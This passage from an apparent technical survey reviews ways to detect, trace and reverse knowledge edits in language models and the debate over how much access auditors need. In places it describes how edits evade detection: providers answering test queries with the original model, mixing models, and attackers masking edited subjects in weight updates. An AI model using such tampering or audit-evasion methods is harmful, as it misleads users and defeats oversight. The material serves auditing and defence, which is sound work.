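The odds are much better if the record consists of prompt families for candidate facts. Suppose the tester stored ten answers about the tower, all of them Paris, and the model now gives ten answers of Rome. If nothing had changed, the chance of so complete a split would be

2 / C(20, 10) = 2 / 184,756 = 0.00001

A tester could check 1,000 facts this way with 10,000 stored answers and 10,000 new ones. The result for a single fact could still meet the stricter threshold of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 that so many tests require. Wording the question differently for each of the ten answers would need no more answers and would also catch edits that work only under some wordings.

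Partial edits are harder to find in a large collection of facts. If the model now answers Rome seven times and Paris three times, the p-value is 0.003. That is good evidence of an edit if the tester already suspected this one fact, but far too weak if the fact is one of 1,000 being tested. The tester could then ask the reference model more questions or, if they have only a file of its answers, collect more new answers to compare with the ten old ones.

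With a record, the tester also doesn't need to find control facts that the model gets equally wrong, because each fact serves as its own control. The tester compares the model's current answers about the tower with its earlier ones.

Control facts still help narrow down the cause. A new model, heavier quantisation or a different temperature would probably affect many answers. If the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but its answers about 99 other landmarks are the same as before, a narrow change is more likely. That could be an edit to the weights, a sentence in the system prompt or a web page that the service now retrieves. If the answers about several Paris landmarks have changed, an edit to one may have affected the others, and the text may not show which one was the intended target.

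A difference on general prompts is much less informative, because it could come from any of these causes or from new hardware, and it doesn't show which fact to check. Both one-token monitors have this limitation, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using its alerts to trigger more detailed tests. If an edit is suspected, it would be sensible to rerun the stored prompt families soon after an alert, and not to skip them just because there was no alert.

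### Proving which model is running

All these tests assume that the tester gets the same service as other users. A provider that recognises test queries can break this assumption by answering them with the original model. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary user prompts and sending each one only once, though they did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked. A provider can also mix answers from two models at random, which weakens any test based on averages.

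Hardware attestation doesn't require sampling. Some processors can use a key built into the chip to sign a statement of which software they have loaded. If the statement includes a hash of the model's weights (a short code computed from the whole file), a customer can compare that hash with the one the developer published. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so attestation could reveal an edit that no practical number of questions would find. Bruckner describes his test as a complement to such schemes, since it makes substitution harder to hide but offers no cryptographic guarantee.

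Attestation needs the provider's cooperation and suitable hardware. A mathematical proof can also show that a particular model produced an answer, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, one system takes several minutes to generate such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

A matching hash proves only that the provider is running the published file. It does not rule out false claims in the system prompt unless the signed statement covers the prompt too. If somebody edited the model before uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face, the published hash would be the hash of the edited model.

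## What activations and weights reveal that text does not

A tester who downloads an open model can read its next-token probabilities, hidden states and weights as well as its answers. Probabilities and hidden states help the tester judge whether a particular fact was edited. The weights can sometimes reveal an edit the tester had no reason to suspect.

### A classifier for candidate facts

The main experiment in *Has this Fact been Edited?* tested a detector that needs more than text. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits with each of ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using facts from zsRE and CounterFact. They kept only edits that also worked on a paraphrase, because a tester would not know the attacker's prompt. This left between 127 and 878 edits for each of the 16 combinations of method, model and dataset, and they added an equal number of unedited facts.

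The detector uses the model's last-layer hidden state and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, both taken at the final token of the question, just before the model answers. AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then labels the fact as edited or unedited. It had only 126 training examples, half of them edited. The table gives F1 scores in percent for GPT-J.

| Editing method and facts | Both kinds of information | Hidden state only | Probabilities only |
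|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, zsRE | 98.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 88.7 | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| MEND, zsRE | 81.4 | 60.4 | 81.9 |
| MALMEN, zsRE | 76.0 | 49.7 | 74.0 |
| ROME, CounterFact | 90.7 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 77.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 |
| MEND, CounterFact | 59.4 | 59.4 | 76.5 |
| MALMEN, CounterFact | 62.0 | 57.1 | 65.2 |

ROME's edits were the easiest to detect because they give the edited facts unusually high probabilities and change the probabilities of other facts much less. MEND raises the probabilities of unedited facts too. Using probabilities alone, the detector caught 96% of MEND's CounterFact edits in GPT-J, but its precision of 63.5% implies that it flagged about 55% of the unedited facts. MALMEN changes the probabilities least. For its zsRE edits, the detector did no better than guessing on either model when it used hidden states alone (49.7% on GPT-J and 48.5%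 on GPT-2 XL).

Access to hidden states did not always help. Probabilities alone beat hidden states alone in 12 of the 16 combinations, and beat the two together in six. The largest gap was for MEND's CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, where the detector scored 73.0% with probabilities alone and 53.6% with both. The hidden state contains at least as much information as the probabilities, because the model computes them from it, but 126 examples were probably too few for the classifier to find the useful part of such a long vector.

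Edits are also easier to detect at some earlier layers than at the last one. In a separate test with logistic regression, edits became detectable at or soon after the layer that the editing method had changed. For ROME's CounterFact edits in GPT-J, the F1 was 90% at the second-to-last layer and 85% at the last.

A tester may not need all 1,000 probabilities. With only the top 10, the score for ROME's zsRE edits in GPT-J fell by 0.4 points. The largest drop was 9.4 points, for MALMEN's CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL. A commercial interface that returns the top 20 log probabilities could therefore supply most of the information this detector uses, but the tester would still need labelled examples of edits to train the detector.

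### Training on one model and testing on another

A tester who suspects that a fine-tuned version of an open model has been edited can get labelled examples by editing a copy of the original. To try this, the researchers trained detectors on edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and applied them to edited versions of both models that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On zsRE, the F1 for GPT-J fell from 98.0% to 91.1% on ROME edits and from 88.7% to 79.4% on MEMIT edits, but hardly changed on MALMEN edits. On CounterFact, the scores rose by 1 to 2 points on ROME and MEMIT edits, and from 62.0% to 69.6% on MALMEN edits.

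They then changed the facts as well, training on one dataset and testing on the other. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Editing method | GPT-J, tested on zsRE | GPT-J, tested on CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, tested on zsRE | GPT-2 XL, tested on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 82.7 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| MEMIT | 73.4 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| MALMEN | 63.7 | 25.9 | 62.1 | 6.8 |

If half of the test facts were edited, as in the main experiment, an F1 of 6.8% means the detector missed at least 93% of the edits. The researchers suggest that MALMEN's changes are subtle and vary between datasets.

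The detectors also did worse when edited and unedited facts had the same answer, such as the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin and the true one that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT's zsRE edits in GPT-J, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3%, so part of the original score may have come from differences between the answers.

All these tests assume that the tester knows the editing method, and half the facts in the main test sets are edited. A broad search is much harder. Suppose again that a tester checks 10,000 facts, 10 of them edited. The 98.0% detector's precision of 98.6% on its balanced test set implies that it flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. It would find nearly all 10 edits but raise about 140 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. For MEMIT, less than 1% of alarms would be right.

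*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no labelled edits or reference model. The tester needs a candidate fact, the released model's weights and activations, and control over the exact tokens that enter the model, which a chat window does not provide. The detector's F1 averaged 84.2% across five models, six datasets and six editing and unlearning methods.

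### Reading the inserted answer from the weights

These detectors would not help a tester who didn't think to ask about the edited fact, such as the location of a bridge in Portugal. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the inserted answer from the edited matrix, without asking about the fact.

Their method, EditScope, trains a model to turn an edited matrix into the answer that somebody inserted:

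1. Make 600 known edits, one at a time, and save the edited matrix from each.
2. Put one of these matrices into the model and give the model five meaningless tokens, which stay the same throughout.
3. Train the other weights in that layer so that the model outputs the inserted answer, and repeat with the other matrices.
4. Put the suspect matrix into the trained model and read its output.

Because the input never changes, the model can produce the right answer only by using the matrix. The table gives the percentage of ROME edits to CounterFact facts for which the model answered correctly. The last column covers relation types that were not in the training data.

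| Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The method worked on more than 99% of MEND's edits. For MEMIT, accuracy was 91% on Qwen2.5 and 66% on Mistral 7B. It failed almost completely on AlphaEdit, with accuracy of 1.9% on GPT-2 XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit makes the inserted answer less dominant in the weights.

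The study describes its method as needing only the edited model, but the 600 training edits appear to have started from the unaltered one. A tester with a copy of the unaltered model could simply compare its weights with those of the edited model. The tester could instead make the training edits on the suspect model, but every training matrix would then also contain the attacker's edit, and the study did not test this.

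A tester who recovers "Rome" must also work out what is supposed to be there. A second classifier predicted the relation type from a compressed version of the edited matrix. It was right 92% to 99% of the time when choosing between two relations. With 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a baseline. A tester who learned that the edit concerned a location in Rome would still have to search for the subject, though among far fewer possible facts.

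### Undoing an edit by removing the strongest patterns

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to bring back many original answers without knowing anything about the edited fact. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern detects how much of direction v is in the input and adds a proportional amount of direction u to the output. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength, and the sum runs from strongest to weakest. ROME's edit is a single pattern added to the old matrix. If the edit is much stronger than the other patterns, it will be close to the first term of the sum, and deleting that term will remove most of the edit.

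Suppose the strongest patterns in the original matrix have strengths of 10, 9 and 8, and the edit adds an unrelated pattern with a strength of 40. Deleting the strongest pattern then removes the edit and leaves the others unchanged. If the edit had a strength of only 3, the tester would have to delete many original patterns before reaching it.

In GPT-2 XL, the first pattern was almost identical to ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, because the edit was spread over several of the top patterns. The table shows the results for 310 ROME edits. "Restored" is the percentage of edits for which the model's next token matched the unedited model's.

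| Model | Restored after deleting 1 pattern | Restored after deleting 15 | Highest share restored | Inserted answer remains after deleting 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 24.5 |

A tester who doesn't know the original answers can't tell which number of deletions works best, but always deleting 15 would have worked almost as well on these models. The tester still needs to know which matrix to treat.

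In one GPT-J example, an edit made the model say that the newsreader Huw Edwards worked for McLaren, and deleting the top patterns restored the original answer, the BBC. In Qwen2.5, an edit that credited Nissan with the BMW 5 Series remained after the deletion. The deletions did little visible damage elsewhere, as Llama 3 did about as well on six general language tests after them as it had with the edits in place.

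Other editing methods were harder to undo. For MEMIT, deleting patterns restored at most 55% of the original answers on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit's changes were so weak compared with the rest of the matrix that the best result on Llama 3, 64%, required deleting 2,162 patterns. For MEND, deleting one pattern from each edited matrix restored 71% to 74%, and deleting more made the results worse.

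A tester could use the treated model as a makeshift reference model and look for questions that it and the untreated model answer differently. This takes less preparation than the mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which was trained on thousands of known edits. But some differences would be side effects of the deletions, and the study does not report how often the treatment changes answers about unedited facts.

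The same deletions can also help show whether a matrix has been edited. The researchers had models continue 100 fragments of Wikipedia text with between 0 and 15 patterns deleted, and counted the different continuations for each fragment. Unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per fragment, and edited GPT-J produced 2.46. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The researchers report no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how reliable this would be for a single suspect model.

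A simpler check, measuring the average cosine similarity between the rows of the edited matrix, worked only on the older models. ROME pushed most rows of GPT-2 XL's matrix in the same direction, which raised the average from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved one way and half the other, so the average hardly changed.

### Comparing the weights before and after

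A tester with a reference model can see at once that two sets of weights differ, but finding out which fact changed takes more work. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show how to do this for edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They present the method mainly as a privacy threat, because a developer who edits out somebody's phone number may reveal whose number it was, but they also suggest using it for auditing.

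The method works because the change to the weights contains the subject's key. Multiplying ROME's change by C, the covariance matrix in its formula, cancels the C⁻¹:

(W′ − W)C = (v∗ − Wk∗)k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Every row of the result is a multiple of k∗, the key for the edited subject. The tester can compute keys for a list of candidate subjects and see which one points in the same direction as k∗. For a batch of edits, the number of independent directions in the change gives the number of edited facts. The tester then ranks each candidate by how much of its key lies in the span of those directions.

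The next step is to find the relation. For each likely subject, the tester tries a list of prompts and measures the entropy H of the next token, which is high when the model is unsure. Editing usually makes the model much more certain about the edited fact, so the method ranks prompts by

score = (H_before − H_after) / H_after

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Asking the old model the highest-ranked question should then produce the original answer.

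Sun and colleagues tested batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and recovered between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects. Prompts were harder to recover. For batches of 100 MEMIT edits, the original answer was among the top 20 results for 74% to 81% of CounterFact facts and 42% to 65% of zsRE facts. The top result was right for about a third of CounterFact facts.

The tester must know the editing algorithm and its settings, and the candidate lists must include the right subject and prompt, as the researchers' lists did by design. The covariance matrix is less of an obstacle, since for MEMIT an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000.

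A method that used only the models' output scores before and after the edits found the subjects nearly as well as the weight-based method for small batches on GPT-J, but it usually got worse as the number of edits grew. For AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits in Llama 3, it found 76% of the subjects in batches of 10 and 45% in batches of 100. The weight-based method found at least 99% in both cases.

An attacker can hide the edited subjects by mixing the keys of unrelated subjects into the update. With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, this moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51, which is almost perfect for 100 subjects, to 394. The edits still worked 96% of the time. The tester would know that somebody had changed the weights but would have trouble identifying the edited facts.

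### Whether auditors need more than queries

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that outside auditors of AI systems need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. They place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access because it adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. "Outside-the-box" access gives auditors information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its data, code and internal test results.

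A major objection to black-box audits is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor can show that a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can make the system pass them without removing the fault. Black-box access also hides how a system's parts contribute to its output. An auditor can't tell, for example, whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter.

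White-box access lets an auditor search for faults more directly, using gradients to look for inputs that make the model fail and activations to check whether it represents something it never mentions. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. A set of harmless conversations is weak evidence that it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could infer a user's politics from the model's activations.

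The argument applies well to knowledge edits, since EditScope can recover an inserted answer even if the auditor never thought to ask about the edited fact. Outside-the-box access might be even more useful, because a developer's records could show who changed the model, when and why. The records would also help auditors tell an honest correction from tampering, which may not be possible from the weights alone.

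Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, view black-box audits more favourably. They argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, partly because the evidence it produces clearly comes from the system under audit. Black-box access also protects trade secrets and costs less, and the same test can work on systems built in different ways. They accept that this access is not always enough and suggest adding log probabilities or related open models where an audit needs them. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process.

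They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access to give the auditor. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, and the party that disputes it has the burden of proof. Once the auditor has set the acceptable error rates, they can use statistics to work out what evidence the test requires. A record of earlier answers might be enough to test for a suspected edit to the Eiffel Tower's location. Showing that nobody has edited any fact in a model would require far more evidence.

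Edits also illustrate the advantages Cen and Alur see in queries. An auditor who gets the answer "Rome" ten times learns what users are being told, whichever method inserted it. EditScope's success depends heavily on the editing method, since it works on over 90% of ROME edits but under 3% of AlphaEdit edits. An auditor with the weights should therefore still query the model. Having the weights doesn't guarantee detection either, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can escape an efficient tester who has the complete model.

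The main objection to deeper access is that secrets or the model itself might leak. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run any analysis without copying the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Such an interface could in principle support every method in this section, but they say designing one that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem.

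Auditors have gained little access since January 2024, when Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "highly limited" and says that developers decide what to allow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that is open to interpretation.

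The debate continued through 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with "Independent Evaluation" in its full name, and an October Reuters report on a dispute over what independent reviews should make public.

### What each kind of access can answer

The results in the table come from different tasks, models and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the kinds of access. For example, an F1 score on a test set in which half the facts are edited is not comparable with the share of inserted answers that a method recovers. Most of the figures also come from the editing method and model that gave the best result.

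| Access | Question it can help answer | What the tester needs beforehand | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, length test | Has somebody edited this candidate fact? | A candidate fact, a prompt family and control facts | None published |
| Text only, trained detector | Has somebody edited this candidate fact? | A candidate fact and labelled edits | Average F1 of 78% on KETIBench, probably inflated by differences between the questions |
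| Token probabilities | Has somebody edited this candidate fact? | A candidate fact and labelled edits made with the same method | F1 of 96.4% for ROME on GPT-J |
| Hidden states and probabilities | Has somebody edited this candidate fact? | A candidate fact and labelled edits made with the same method | F1 of 98.0% for ROME on GPT-J |
| Weights, activations and control of input tokens | Has somebody edited this candidate fact? | A candidate fact | Average F1 of 84.2% across editing and unlearning methods |
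| Edited weights | What answer did somebody insert? | About 600 known edits and the location of the edited matrix | 99.7% of answers recovered, for a corrected version of ROME on GPT-2 XL |
| Edited weights | What did the model say before the edit? | The location of the edited matrix, and a question about the fact | 94.5% of next tokens restored for ROME on GPT-2 XL |
| Weights before and after | Which subjects did somebody edit? | A reference model, the editing algorithm and a list of candidate subjects | Up to 100% of subjects recovered in batches of 10 edits |
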